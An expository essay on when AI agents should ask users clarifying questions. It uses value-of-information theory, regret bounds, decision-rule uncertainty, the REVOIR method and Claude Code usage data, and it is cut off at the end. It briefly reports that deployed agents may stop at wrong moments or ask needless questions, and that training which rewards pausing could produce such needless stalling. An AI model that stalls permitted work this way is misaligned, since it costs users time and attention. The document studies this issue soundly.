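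All these values depend on the prior. An agent that has only a feasible set can't compute them, but it can compute the highest value that any prior could give. If $\pi$ ranges over randomised policies as well as ordinary ones, expected regret is linear in the mixing probabilities and also linear in $p$. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then allows the agent to swap the order of maximising and minimising:

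$$\max_p \text{VPI}(p) = \max_p \min_\pi \sum_i p_i\,\text{Regret}(\pi, r_i) = \min_\pi \max_p \sum_i p_i\,\text{Regret}(\pi, r_i) = \min_\pi \max_i \text{Regret}(\pi, r_i).$$

In the last step, the worst prior for a given policy puts all its weight on the hypothesis where that policy's regret is largest, so the final expression is the minimax regret. The result holds for any finite list of hypotheses and finite set of options. It also holds for Regan and Boutilier's feasible sets, because only their finitely many corners matter.

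The theorem depends on allowing randomised policies. If the agent could write only the short summary or the long report, a perfect answer would be worth at most 10 under any prior, but the minimax regret would be 20. If the agent may toss a coin to choose between them, the minimax regret falls to 10, and the two values are equal.

For a one-off decision, a query is therefore never worth making if it reduces the agent's reward by more than the minimax regret, whatever the prior and however good the answer. In the report example, this limit is 4. The agent doesn't need to calculate the minimax regret exactly, because the largest regret of any policy is also a valid limit, though a looser one.

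A question may not be worth asking even if asking it takes less reward than the ceiling. In the three-hypothesis case, the minimax regret is also 4, but a perfect answer is worth only 1.2 at the stated odds. An agent that maximises expected reward would not give up 2 units of reward for that answer. An agent that follows minimax regret would, because asking has a regret of 2 under every hypothesis and the combined report can have a regret of 4. This second agent values the answer as if it held whichever prior makes the answer most valuable.

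### Break-even prices

A good hedge lowers the value of an answer to an agent. If the agent's only alternative were to do nothing, which scores 0 under both hypotheses, a perfect answer would be worth 10. An answer that is right with probability $q \geq 1/2$ is worth $20q - 10$ when the alternative is doing nothing, and $\max(0, 20q - 16)$ when the alternative is the combined report.

| How often the answer is right | Value if the agent can write the combined report | Value if it can only do nothing instead |
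|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 2 |
| 80% | 0 | 6 |
| 90% | 2 | 8 |
| 100% | 4 | 10 |

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find a similar threshold in a moral example. A foundation leader can give $10 million to either malaria prevention or campaigns for cage-free eggs. The malaria grant would provide 100,000 years of healthy life. The campaigns would move 380 million hens out of cages. She is 99% sure that this has no value, and gives 1% probability to the view that each hen's improvement is worth a hundredth of a healthy year, which would make the campaigns worth 3.8 million years. Their expected value is therefore 38,000 years, less than the malaria grant's. Learning for certain which view is true has a 1% chance of changing her decision and gaining 3.7 million years, so it is worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's price of $100 per healthy year.

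Studying moral philosophy won't give her a perfect answer. If the weight of philosophical argument is right 90% of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million. At 75% the value falls to about $300,000, and below about 73% it is zero, because even an argument in favour of the hens would leave malaria prevention ahead. These credences are invented, as the book says, and nobody knows how reliable philosophical argument is. The book suggests using experience to estimate roughly how often earlier study changed one's view and how much better the resulting decisions were.

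An answer is worth more if the agent can use it again. Suppose the same user wants a report every week, and each week's score counts 0.95 times as much as the score of the week before. A perfect answer at the start gains 4 every week, for a total of

$$4\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \cdots) = \frac{4}{1-0.95} = 80.$$

The ceiling for a one-off decision no longer applies, since the minimax regret of the whole series is also 80. The value of 80 assumes that the agent would otherwise never find out what the user wants. If the user's reaction to the first report revealed this, asking at the start would improve only that report, and the answer would be worth 4 again. The value of 80 also assumes that the user stays. With a 10% chance after each report that the agent moves to a new user, the value falls to 4/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 27.6.

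*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that earn a reward at every step but must accept a penalty to see it. In the simplest version, where the agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, the best strategy is to observe the reward for a number of steps and then stop for good. If observing isn't worth the penalty at one step, it won't be worth it at the next, because the agent has learned nothing new and has less time left to use what it might learn.

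Deciding when to stop gathering observations is the hard part. One more observation rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that values each observation separately will often value the next one at zero and stop too early. In the report example, one answer that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing to an agent that can write the combined report. Two independent answers of that quality agree 68% of the time, and then they are right about 94% of the time. The agent follows them when they agree and writes the combined report when they don't, for an expected score of 7.92, which makes the pair worth 1.92. Asking the same person the same question twice is unlikely to help in this way, because the second answer will probably repeat any mistake in the first.

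### Learning a lot without acting differently

A question can remove a lot of uncertainty and still be worth nothing to the agent. Researchers often measure a question's value by how much it reduces *entropy*, the usual measure of uncertainty. One bit of entropy is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In the report example, an answer that is right 80% of the time removes 0.28 bits of the agent's one bit, but is worth nothing. Suppose the user also has a favourite colour for the cover, equally likely to be any of eight, but the company template makes every cover grey. Asking about the colour would remove three bits, three times as much as a perfect answer about the length, and would also be worth nothing.

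Learning the truth can also be worth a lot when little uncertainty remains. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that the hens don't matter, so the entropy of her beliefs is only about 0.08 bits, but removing that uncertainty is worth $3.7 million.

Krueger and colleagues point out that knowing a state's reward is also useless if the state occurs whatever the agent does. A chess player, for example, sees the starting position exactly once per game, so knowing its reward can't help the player choose a move. The researchers built a test environment shaped like a long Y, in which every policy leads through the same corridor to a fork. An ideal agent would accept a penalty to see the rewards only at the ends of the two branches.

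Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two measures in their clarification method for language models. One version valued questions by the expected gain in the quality of the final answer, and the other by the expected fall in entropy. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, the first version's quality score peaked at 0.553 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The second never scored above 0.540, and at its largest budget it averaged 9.1 questions and scored 0.536. The gap in quality is small, and another language model played the user, but the second version clearly asked many questions that barely improved the answer. In a household task that involved cooking to someone's hidden preferences, the first version almost matched an agent that always asked, with about an eleventh of the questions.

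### What the theorem assumes

The proof that information never has negative value depends on several premises:

- The agent maximises expected reward, both before and after the answer, and expects to keep doing so.
- It has a single probability for each hypothesis and updates it by Bayes' rule, with a correct model of how people answer.
- Asking doesn't change the available policies or what they are worth, apart from a cost that the agent counts separately.
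- The agent can act on the answer.
- All the reward hypotheses, and the cost of the question, are on a common scale.

The last premise affects the

 size of an answer's value more than whether that value is positive. If every score under H2 is ten times as large, a perfect answer in the report example is worth 10 instead of 4, so an agent with the wrong scale will give up too much or too little to ask its questions.

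A wrong model of the user can make a free answer harmful. If the agent believes the user's answers are right 90% of the time but they are right only 60% of the time, it will follow them and score 2 on average, when it could have scored 6 by ignoring them. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to evidence that the agent isn't sure it has read correctly, such as an unclear answer, provided the agent can say how strongly the evidence favours each possibility.

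Asking sometimes changes the outcomes themselves. Bradley and Steele give the example of a friend who offers to reveal the ending of a novel or the details of a surprise party. Even though the friend charges nothing, the information spoils what the listener was looking forward to. An agent likewise spoils a surprise by asking the user whether they would like one.

The fourth premise can fail for language models, which draft a few candidate responses and pick the best instead of searching through all possible responses. Good's proof assumes that the agent has the same options before and after the answer, but a model writes new drafts once it knows more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that if scores span a range of $D$ and each of $K$ independent drafts misses the best option with probability at most $\delta$, the average loss from drafting is at most $D\,\delta^K$. The answer still helps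 if its expected gain is larger than that bound. In the report example, the range is 20 and the gain from a perfect answer is 4. If each draft has an even chance of being the wrong document, three drafts guarantee a benefit on average, since 20 × 0.5³ is 2.5, which is less than 4.

All the break-even points so far also treat the agent's first attempt as final. Suppose the user can reject the wrong document before it does any harm and then receive the right one, and that each rejection lowers the score by $k$. An agent that guesses is right half the time, so its expected score is $10 - k/2$. Asking is better only if it lowers the score by less than $k/2$, and guessing beats the combined report whenever $k$ is below 8. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their method made this adjustment, asking fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers. It also needed fewer questions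 and corrections in total, while every other method in the comparison needed more.

### Agents without a single probability

The theorem can fail for an agent that has a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Bradley and Steele describe two urns with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how many of each color are in each urn. Someone picks an urn by tossing a fair coin and draws a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and costs 1 if it is white.

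Before learning which urn the coin selected, the agent gives black a probability of exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1. If it learns that the marble comes from the first urn, black could have any probability from 0 to 1, because that urn's marbles could be anything from all white to all black. The bet's expected value could then be anywhere from −1 to 3. Learning that the marble comes from the second urn has the same effect. Philosophers call this widening *dilation*.

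Now suppose the agent always picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest, a rule related to maximin. It would take the bet if it didn't know the urn, but refuse it after learning the urn, whichever urn it was. Since refusing is worth 0, the agent would give up almost 1 in expected value to avoid free information, because it knows the information would change its choice. If it could commit in advance to taking the bet whatever it learned, the information would do no harm.

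Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but they don't want to give up sets of probabilities. They favour a permissive rule that excludes an option only if another option dominates it. They prove that this rule never requires the agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it allows the agent to do so. This is only partly reassuring for an agent that has to act without supervision, because something else in its design has to choose among the permitted options.

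### Uncertainty about the decision rule

An agent may also be unsure how to weigh risks. Russell tests this case with a character called Rita, who owns a sticker worth 32 to her. She can give it up for a bet on a fair coin that pays a mug worth 96 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Rita thinks two rules for choosing are equally likely to be correct. One is expected utility (EU), the philosophers' term for expected reward. The other is a form of *risk-weighted expected utility* (REU), which starts from the worst possible result $u_0$ and adds each step up to a better result, weighted by the square of the probability of doing at least that well:

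$$\text{REU} = u_0 + p_1^2\,(u_1 - u_0) + p_2^2\,(u_2 - u_1) + \cdots$$

Squaring the probabilities makes unlikely improvements count for less than they do in ordinary expected utility. The gamble has an expected utility of 48, more than the 32 for keeping the sticker, but its risk-weighted value is only (1/2)² × 96 = 24.

An oracle offers to tell Rita for free which rule is correct. She would then gamble if the correct rule is EU and pass if it is REU. There are four equally likely cases.

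| Rita's choice | EU correct, heads | EU correct, tails | REU correct, heads | REU correct, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 96 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

Asking has an expected utility of 40 and a risk-weighted value of (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 22. The third column below averages the values under the two rules, and the fourth gives an alternative that Russell calls expected conditional choiceworthiness.

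| Rita's choice | EU | REU | Average of the two | Expected conditional choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Asking ranks below gambling under EU, under REU and under their average. Any other way of combining the first two columns also ranks it lower, as long as it preserves the rankings they share. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because it covers only agents who are certain to go on maximising expected utility, and Rita might hear that she should follow REU instead. Under either rule, asking the oracle amounts to choosing at random between gambling and passing, and neither rule ranks a random choice above the better option.

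Expected conditional choiceworthiness judges each case by the rule that is correct in that case. If EU is correct, asking leads to the gamble, which is worth 48 under EU. If REU is correct, asking leads Rita to keep the sticker, which is worth 32 under REU. The average is 40, so Rita should ask.

In the report example, asking scores 10 before costs only because H1's scores apply when H1 is true and H2's apply when H2 is true. Suppose the agent instead judged asking by H1's scores alone, even when H1 is false. Asking leads to a summary half the time and a long report half the time, which averages 0 under H1's scores, less than the combined report's 6. The same is true under H2's scores. An agent that averaged these two judgments would never ask, even if asking had no cost. A designer makes this mistake by replacing the hypotheses with their mean reward function before evaluating a question.

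Russell proves that if a ranking always makes it worthwhile to learn the correct theory, it must combine conditional judgments of this kind, though it may weight them differently. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, argues that free information about decision rules isn't always valuable. Learning that a pessimistic rule is correct can lower the value of every option without changing which is best. It seems debatable whether that is a real loss, since the person makes the same choice and faces the same outcomes.

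A second character, Rico, shows that an agent can't always value both kinds of information. Rico is also unsure which attitude to risk is correct. EU and REU now stand for rules that each agree with their earlier version if correct, but don't settle what to do when the agent is unsure which rule is correct. Rico can keep 23 for certain or take a gamble that depends on two fair coins and on which rule is correct.

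| Correct rule | Gamble pays if both coins land heads | Gamble pays if only the first lands heads | Gamble pays if the first lands tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| REU | 96 | 0 | 32 |

If EU is correct, the gamble and the certain 23 are equally good. If REU is correct, the gamble is worth 22, so passing is better. Someone who values information about the correct rule should therefore pass.

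Now suppose Rico can look at the first coin before deciding. If it lands heads, the gamble has a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² × 96 = 24, and if it lands tails, the value is 32. Both are more than 23, so Rico would take the gamble whichever way the coin landed. Looking therefore leads to the same result as committing to the gamble, which is worse than passing, so Rico should refuse to look even though looking is free. Under EU, the options are still tied.

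Russell finds the conflict puzzling and doesn't decide which principle to give up. One could accept either that learning the correct rule isn't always worthwhile, or that someone who takes risk aversion seriously should sometimes avoid learning ordinary facts. The conflict arises here because Rico gives some weight to REU. An agent that is certain it should maximise expected reward, and is unsure only about the reward function, can value both kinds of information.

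## Choosing which questions to pay for

A question is worth asking if the answer improves the agent's decision enough to outweigh the drawbacks of asking. But an agent usually has many possible questions, and each answer changes how useful the others are. It has to choose which to ask first and needs a rule for when to stop.

### Three targets for a question

An agent can look for the question that removes the most uncertainty, the one that most reduces its minimax regret, or the one that most raises the expected score of its next decision. These can be three different questions. Suppose the agent knows how long the report should be but is unsure about three details:

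- The user may like any of eight cover colours, but the company template makes every cover grey.
- The user wants British or American spelling, at even odds, and the wrong one lowers the score by 2.
- There is a 2% chance that the user wants client names removed. Leaving them in would then lower the score by 30, while removing names that the user wanted would lower it by 10.

| Question | Entropy removed | Reduction in minimax regret | Gain in expected score |
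|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour do you like? | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| British or American spelling? | 1 bit | 2 | 1 |
| Should I remove client names? | 0.14 bits | 10 | 0.6 |

The regret column is for an agent that picks one option rather than randomising between them. If it couldn't ask, an agent that follows minimax regret would ignore the 2% probability and remove the names, which limits its regret to 10. An agent that maximises expected score would leave them in and lose 30 in one case out of fifty, or 0.6 on average.

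The target also affects when the agent stops asking. If each question reduces reward by 0.8, the expected-score agent asks only about spelling, while the regret agent asks about names and spelling. An agent that aims to reduce entropy can't compare its gain with that reduction, because the gain is in bits. Its designer has to choose either a level of certainty at which it stops or an exchange rate between bits and reward.

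Two questions can remove the same amount of uncertainty and still differ in value. In the three-hypothesis case, where the full report is 90% likely, "do you want a summary?" and "do you want slides?" each single out a hypothesis that is 5% likely, so each removes 0.29 bits. The summary question is worth 1, because it turns a score of −10 into 10 one time in twenty. The slides question is worth only 0.2, because the agent can't make slides and can only raise its score from −15 to −11.

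Asking "Do you want the full report?" is worth 1.2, as much as learning exactly what the user wants. If the user says no, the agent still doesn't know whether they want a summary or slides, but the short summary is the best document in both cases.

### Asking about the rewards that matter

Regan and Boutilier choose questions to reduce regret, because their agent knows which reward functions are possible but not how probable each one is. The agent asks whether a reward is at least the midpoint between its current bounds, so either a yes or a no halves the gap. A user who finds such numbers difficult can answer an equivalent question by choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble.

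The agent still has to decide which reward to ask about. One rule picks the reward with the widest gap. Another, the *current solution* strategy, also considers how much each reward affects the policies under comparison. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the gap, $f$ the visitation frequencies of the agent's minimax-regret policy, and $g$ those of the rival policy that causes it the most regret. The agent asks about the state and action with the largest

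$$\Delta(s,a)\,\max\{f(s,a),\,g(s,a)\}.$$

For example, a gap of 10 on an action with a visitation frequency of 0.1 gives 1, while a gap of 2 on an action with a frequency of 5 gives 10. An action that neither policy takes gives 0, no matter how large its gap.

Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. A simulated user answered every question correctly. With the current solution strategy, minimax regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The gaps between the bounds still added up to 67.8% of their original total. Always halving the widest gap reduced that total to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. With the current solution strategy, the user answered no questions about most of the 1,000 rewards in the 20 problems, and up to eight about a few important ones.

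The policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, but the agent couldn't tell, because it can't observe its regret under the true reward function. It can calculate only the minimax regret, which is the most its policy could be losing, and it has to keep asking until this falls below the loss the user will accept. Many of the later questions therefore helped prove that the policy was good but did little to improve it.

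In a second test, an agent divided three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. Questions about rewards are hard to answer here, because calculating an allocation's value to a server takes intensive optimisation and simulation. The task had 90 states and 10 actions, and so 900 rewards. Both minimax regret and true regret were almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 106 different rewards on average, or 12% of the total. When the agent used maximin policies to choose its questions, it spread them over 68% of the rewards and did worse on every measure.

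The agent therefore needs to resolve its uncertainty about the reward only as far as the decision requires. It can be certain which policy is best while knowing very little about most of the reward function. However, the experiments depend on the user never making a mistake, because one wrong answer would permanently remove the intended reward from the feasible set.

### Telling the best candidates apart

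In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) developed a similar approach for agents with a posterior. In their example, a robot collects food for someone and can ask them to rate each item. It has time for only four moves, and only two routes could be the best. Both routes pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so ratings of those two items can't help the robot choose. It needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

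To find such questions in general, the method draws reward functions from the posterior and computes a good policy for each. These policies are the candidates. It then selects the two candidates whose difference in value is the most uncertain, and the question that is most informative about that difference:

$$(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi')\big], \qquad q^* = \arg\max_{q}\, I\big[V_r(\pi_1)-V_r(\pi_2);\, y_q\big].$$

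Here $r$ is the uncertain reward function, $H$ is entropy, $y_q$ is the answer to question $q$, and $I$ is the expected fall in entropy from hearing that answer.

The method measures uncertainty only about a quantity that bears on the choice of policy, which isn't quite the same as measuring the value of an answer. If one policy is better than another by somewhere between 10 and 30 points, the difference is very uncertain, but the agent should pick the same policy anywhere in that range, so a question that only narrows the range is wasted. The agent is less likely to ask such questions if it compares only policies that are each best under some plausible reward function.

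In two of the experiments, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, regret was 2.4 for a swimming robot and 2.2 for a four-legged one. With three other ways of choosing questions, including the standard method of maximising information about the reward function, regret was about 12 to 13 for the swimming robot and 15 to 18 for the four-legged one. The better policies didn't always come with a reward model that was more accurate overall.

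The results were less clear elsewhere. In a driving simulator, the method had only a small advantage over the standard one. On eight common control tasks, where the agent learned from 1,400 comparisons, the method did better on average but worse than random questions on a few tasks. In the corridor tests, it took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the alternatives, because it had to keep training candidate policies. The method is worth using only when human answers cost much more than computing time. In these experiments, a program gave all the answers.

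Lindner and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may be poor at learning reward functions for use in other environments. The robot that never asked about pears will have to ask once it reaches a place where it can collect them. A designer who expects the agent to face many tasks should consider an answer's value across all of them, which could justify questions that the current task doesn't need.

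### Deciding when to stop

In work that began as a 2016 workshop paper, Krueger and colleagues also studied when an agent that pays to see rewards should stop paying. Choosing between options with unknown average rewards is harder for such an agent than in the usual version of the problem, where the agent sees every reward for free. Over $n$ steps, the worst-case regret of the best possible strategy grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, compared with $n^{1/2}$ in the usual version. The difference comes from options that are nearly equal. An agent that sees rewards for free loses little by trying a slightly worse option, but an agent that pays loses the full price of each observation, however small the gap.

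Some standard strategies don't work for deciding when to ask a question. For instance, an agent that draws one reward function from its posterior at each step and takes the best action under it will never ask. Giving up reward for an answer is never best under any single reward function, because an agent that knew the function would have nothing to learn.

To avoid stopping too early, as an agent does when it values one observation at a time, the paper proposes to estimate $\hat m$, the number of observations that would be needed for the second-best option to overtake the best. If each observation costs $c$, the agent keeps paying as long as

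$$c\,\hat m < \alpha \times (\text{expected regret from committing now}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that the designer sets. In simulations with 10,000 steps, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it held up better when the price changed.

In the original report example, if each answer is right 80% of the time, one answer is worth nothing and two independent answers are worth 1.92, so the agent should start asking if each costs less than 0.96. The agent needs two answers to change its mind, and committing to the combined report has an expected regret of 4, so under the rule with $\alpha = 1$ it would start asking at any price below 2 per answer, about twice the correct threshold. An $\alpha$ of 0.48 would be right here, but the designer can't know that without solving the problem the rule was meant to avoid.

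For problems with many states, Krueger and colleagues tried setting the number of observations of each state in proportion to the value of knowing its reward and the number of episodes left, divided by the price of an observation. This method did best in the Y-shaped environment, where the agent can't avoid most of the states. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, it earned more reward than the alternatives but spent so much on observations that it did worse overall. When the price was high in the chain, an agent that never paid for an observation did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues describe these small experiments as limited in scope.

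### Simulating answers before asking

An assistant that works in ordinary language has no list of reward hypotheses to start from, and can ask nearly anything. REVOIR, the clarification method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, uses a language model to produce the hypotheses, the questions and the likely answers. In their question-answering experiments, it works as follows:

1. The language model proposes five things the user might mean and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. Dividing each rating by their total gives the probabilities.
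2. The model drafts a reply and scores it from 0 to 1 against each of the five meanings. The average, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of acting now.
3. The model drafts five questions. For each question and each meaning, it writes the answer it would expect from a user who meant that. It then updates the probabilities, drafts a new reply and scores it.
4. The average of these scores, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, is the value of asking that question.
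5. If the best question has a higher value than acting now, the assistant asks it and starts again with the user's real answer. Otherwise, it sends its reply.

The method uses ratings from the model because the probabilities a language model assigns to text can change with irrelevant features, such as typos or length.

Users set the penalty by choosing how many words they are willing to read and write per message. The penalty is zero up to that limit, then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. It discourages long questions but not a long series of short ones, so it doesn't account for the irritation of a user who has already answered six.

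The calculation changes if the user can correct the reply. Let $R$ be the expected score of the first reply, $R'$ the expected score of a second reply after a correction, $c$ the cost of making the correction, and $w_{\max}$ the probability of the most likely meaning. The value of acting is then approximately

$$V_{\text{act}} \approx R + (1-w_{\max})\,(R' - c).$$

Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A reply scores 0.9 if it fits the user's meaning and 0 if it doesn't, and a question or a correction lowers the score by 0.1. If the user can't correct a wrong reply, replying at once has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and asking first scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct it, the expected score for replying at once rises to 0.63 + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.87, so the assistant should reply without asking. Replying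 at once then scores higher because a correction is needed only 30% of the time, while asking first lowers the score every time.

The formula is less suitable for hedged replies. It sets the chance of a correction at $1-w_{\max}$ whatever the reply contains, on the assumption that any reply needing a correction would have scored about 0. A reply that covers both meanings and scores 0.8 under each would probably need no correction, but the formula still adds 0.3 × 0.8 for one and gives the reply a value of 1.04, above the maximum score of 1. An assistant using this formula may therefore hedge too readily when users can correct it.

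### How REVOIR performed

The first set of tests used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions with a correct answer for each meaning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.495 out of 1 when it answered without asking for clarification. When it was shown the correct answer and rephrased it, it scored 0.619, which was roughly the most that clarification could achieve. REVOIR closed a third of the gap between these scores with about two questions per conversation and nearly half of it with 5.6, so most of the benefit came from the first few questions.

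With a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, the version that maximised information gain and another method that aimed to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR in quality but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

When the simulated user could correct a reply, REVOIR with the small Llama model scored 0.57 after an average of 3.6 questions and corrections. The information-gain version scored 0.58 but needed 6.9. A simpler method, which asked until its uncertainty fell below a fixed threshold, needed as many as 12 and still scored lower than REVOIR. The best method depends on how much the user's effort counts against the quality of the reply. REVOIR was best if each question or correction counted as a loss of at least 0.002 points of quality, or 0.008 when the user couldn't make corrections. If effort didn't count at all, another method was slightly better in both cases.

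The second test, ADAPT, is the cooking task with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. After seeing examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR met 56.0% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this task met about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR.

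Part of that advantage probably came from the examples, which improved REVOIR's estimate of what people tend to want. Without them, it met 49.5%, about the same as the assistant that always asked. The evidence that REVOIR needs fewer questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces better results than always asking. REVOIR was also at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before it began to cook, while the other methods could ask along the way.

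Longer reasoning was no substitute for this calculation. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini without REVOIR at five levels of reasoning effort, it asked very few questions above the "low" setting, and the quality of its answers improved little and unevenly. They suggest that reasoning models used the extra effort to improve their answer to the question as they understood it, without checking whether they had understood it correctly. The tests used smaller models, so the largest ones may behave differently.

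The users in these tests were language models following a script, and so was the judge that scored the answers. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the judge about which answers were better in 41 of 57. REVOIR also held up when the simulated user was inattentive. But these tests don't show how well the method works with real people who get bored, change their minds or leave.

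REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. It assumes the assistant will act right after the next answer, so it misses questions that are useful only in combination, such as those in the report example, whose answers are right 80% of the time.

### When deployed agents stop to ask

Evidence from real users comes mainly from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew with task complexity.

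The agent's reasons for stopping show that only some of its questions concern the intended reward:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The clearest cases of asking what the user wants are offering a choice and clarifying a request, which together make up 48% of the stops. A password or a test result tells the agent how to do the task, though it may still be worth stopping for. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, because privacy rules prevented people from reading the sessions.

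Claude stops to ask questions more often on complex tasks, as one would expect from an agent that asks when it is uncertain, but this doesn't show that it asks the right questions. Anthropic notes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. To measure the value of the questions, one would need to know what the agent would have done without the answers.

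Users also seem to rely more on corrections as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. This fits the calculation that corrections burden users less than questions, because only some users need to make one. Other explanations are possible, since experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the default settings require approval until the user changes them.

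Corrections work only if the agent's mistake can be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent should be much more willing to ask before taking one of these actions. Some reversible actions still take a lot of work or money to undo, so guessing isn't always safe for the other 99.2% either.

### What developers tell their models

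Developers also use training and written guidance to influence how often a model asks questions. In a post about trustworthy agents, Anthropic describes putting Claude into ambiguous situations during training and rewarding it for pausing instead of making an assumption. Anthropic distinguishes gaps the agent can fill through research from questions of preference that only the user can settle. It also recognises that an agent that stops at every question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

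Rewarding pauses could teach a model to pause whenever a request is ambiguous, even if resolving the ambiguity wouldn't change what it does. That would be closer to targeting entropy than to targeting the value of an answer. Whether this happens presumably depends on whether training also includes requests where the ambiguity makes no difference, such as an unspecified cover colour that the template will override.

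OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the document tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is close to a value-of-information test, since asking is useful when different assumptions lead to different actions, but the document doesn't define how sensitive an action must be to justify a question.

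In March 2026, OpenAI said it expects models working as agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The company updated the document on 29 October, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the current version as reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Under this version, models should use good judgement where instructions don't cover a case, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

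### Delay, attention and unanswered questions

When deciding whether to ask a question, an agent should count the delay while it waits for a reply as well as the time the user takes to read and answer. Suppose the report loses 0.5 points for every hour of delay and the user takes four hours to reply. Asking then loses 2 points, even if the user spent only a minute on the question. The question would still be worth asking in the original example, where a perfect answer is worth 4 points, but not in the three-hypothesis case, where it is worth 1.2.

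Delay matters more as agents work for longer on their own. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who expects the agent to work for most of an hour may well do something else, so a question five minutes in could stop the work until they return. The agent can reduce this delay by asking before it starts, or by continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer. For example, it can collect the data for the report while it waits to hear about the spelling.

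Krueger and colleagues point out that keeping someone available to answer is also expensive. An agent that acts much faster than a person can respond can't get an answer at every step, however much it would give up for one.

Anthropic reports that repeated requests for approval cause friction and that users sometimes stop paying attention to them. If a user replies to only half of the agent's questions, and silence reveals nothing about what they want, a question whose perfect answer is worth 4 has an expected value of 2. The penalty for asking must still be subtracted, whether or not the user replies.

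One question can also reduce the value of the next. Suppose the agent has a minor question now, worth 0.5, and will have an important one later, worth 4. If asking the minor question lowers the chance of a reply to the important one from 100% to 80%, the agent gains 0.5 but loses 0.8 in expected value. An agent that evaluates each question separately will overlook this loss and ask the minor question anyway.

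Combining questions saves the user's attention by interrupting them only once. Claude Code's *Plan Mode* does this by showing the whole plan at the start, so the user can edit and approve it before the agent acts. But the agent has to choose all the questions before it hears any answers. If it asks both whether to remove client names and which names to remove, a user who wants to keep them all reads the second question unnecessarily. Combining therefore works best when the questions are short and the answer to one doesn't decide whether another is worth asking.

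## What no amount of questioning can settle

Some questions would get the same answer whichever reward hypothesis is true, so the agent can ask them any number of times without changing the probabilities of the hypotheses. *Partial identifiability* means that several reward hypotheses remain possible even with unlimited data of a given kind.

### Two reward functions that predict the same behaviour

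Suppose a robot can be at its dock or at a workbench. At each step it stays or moves to the other place, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. The robot has two hypotheses about what its principal wants.

| What the robot does | Reward under A | Reward under B |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Moves from the dock to the bench | 0 | 18 |
| Stays at the bench | 1 | −1 |
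| Moves from the bench to the dock | 0 | −20 |

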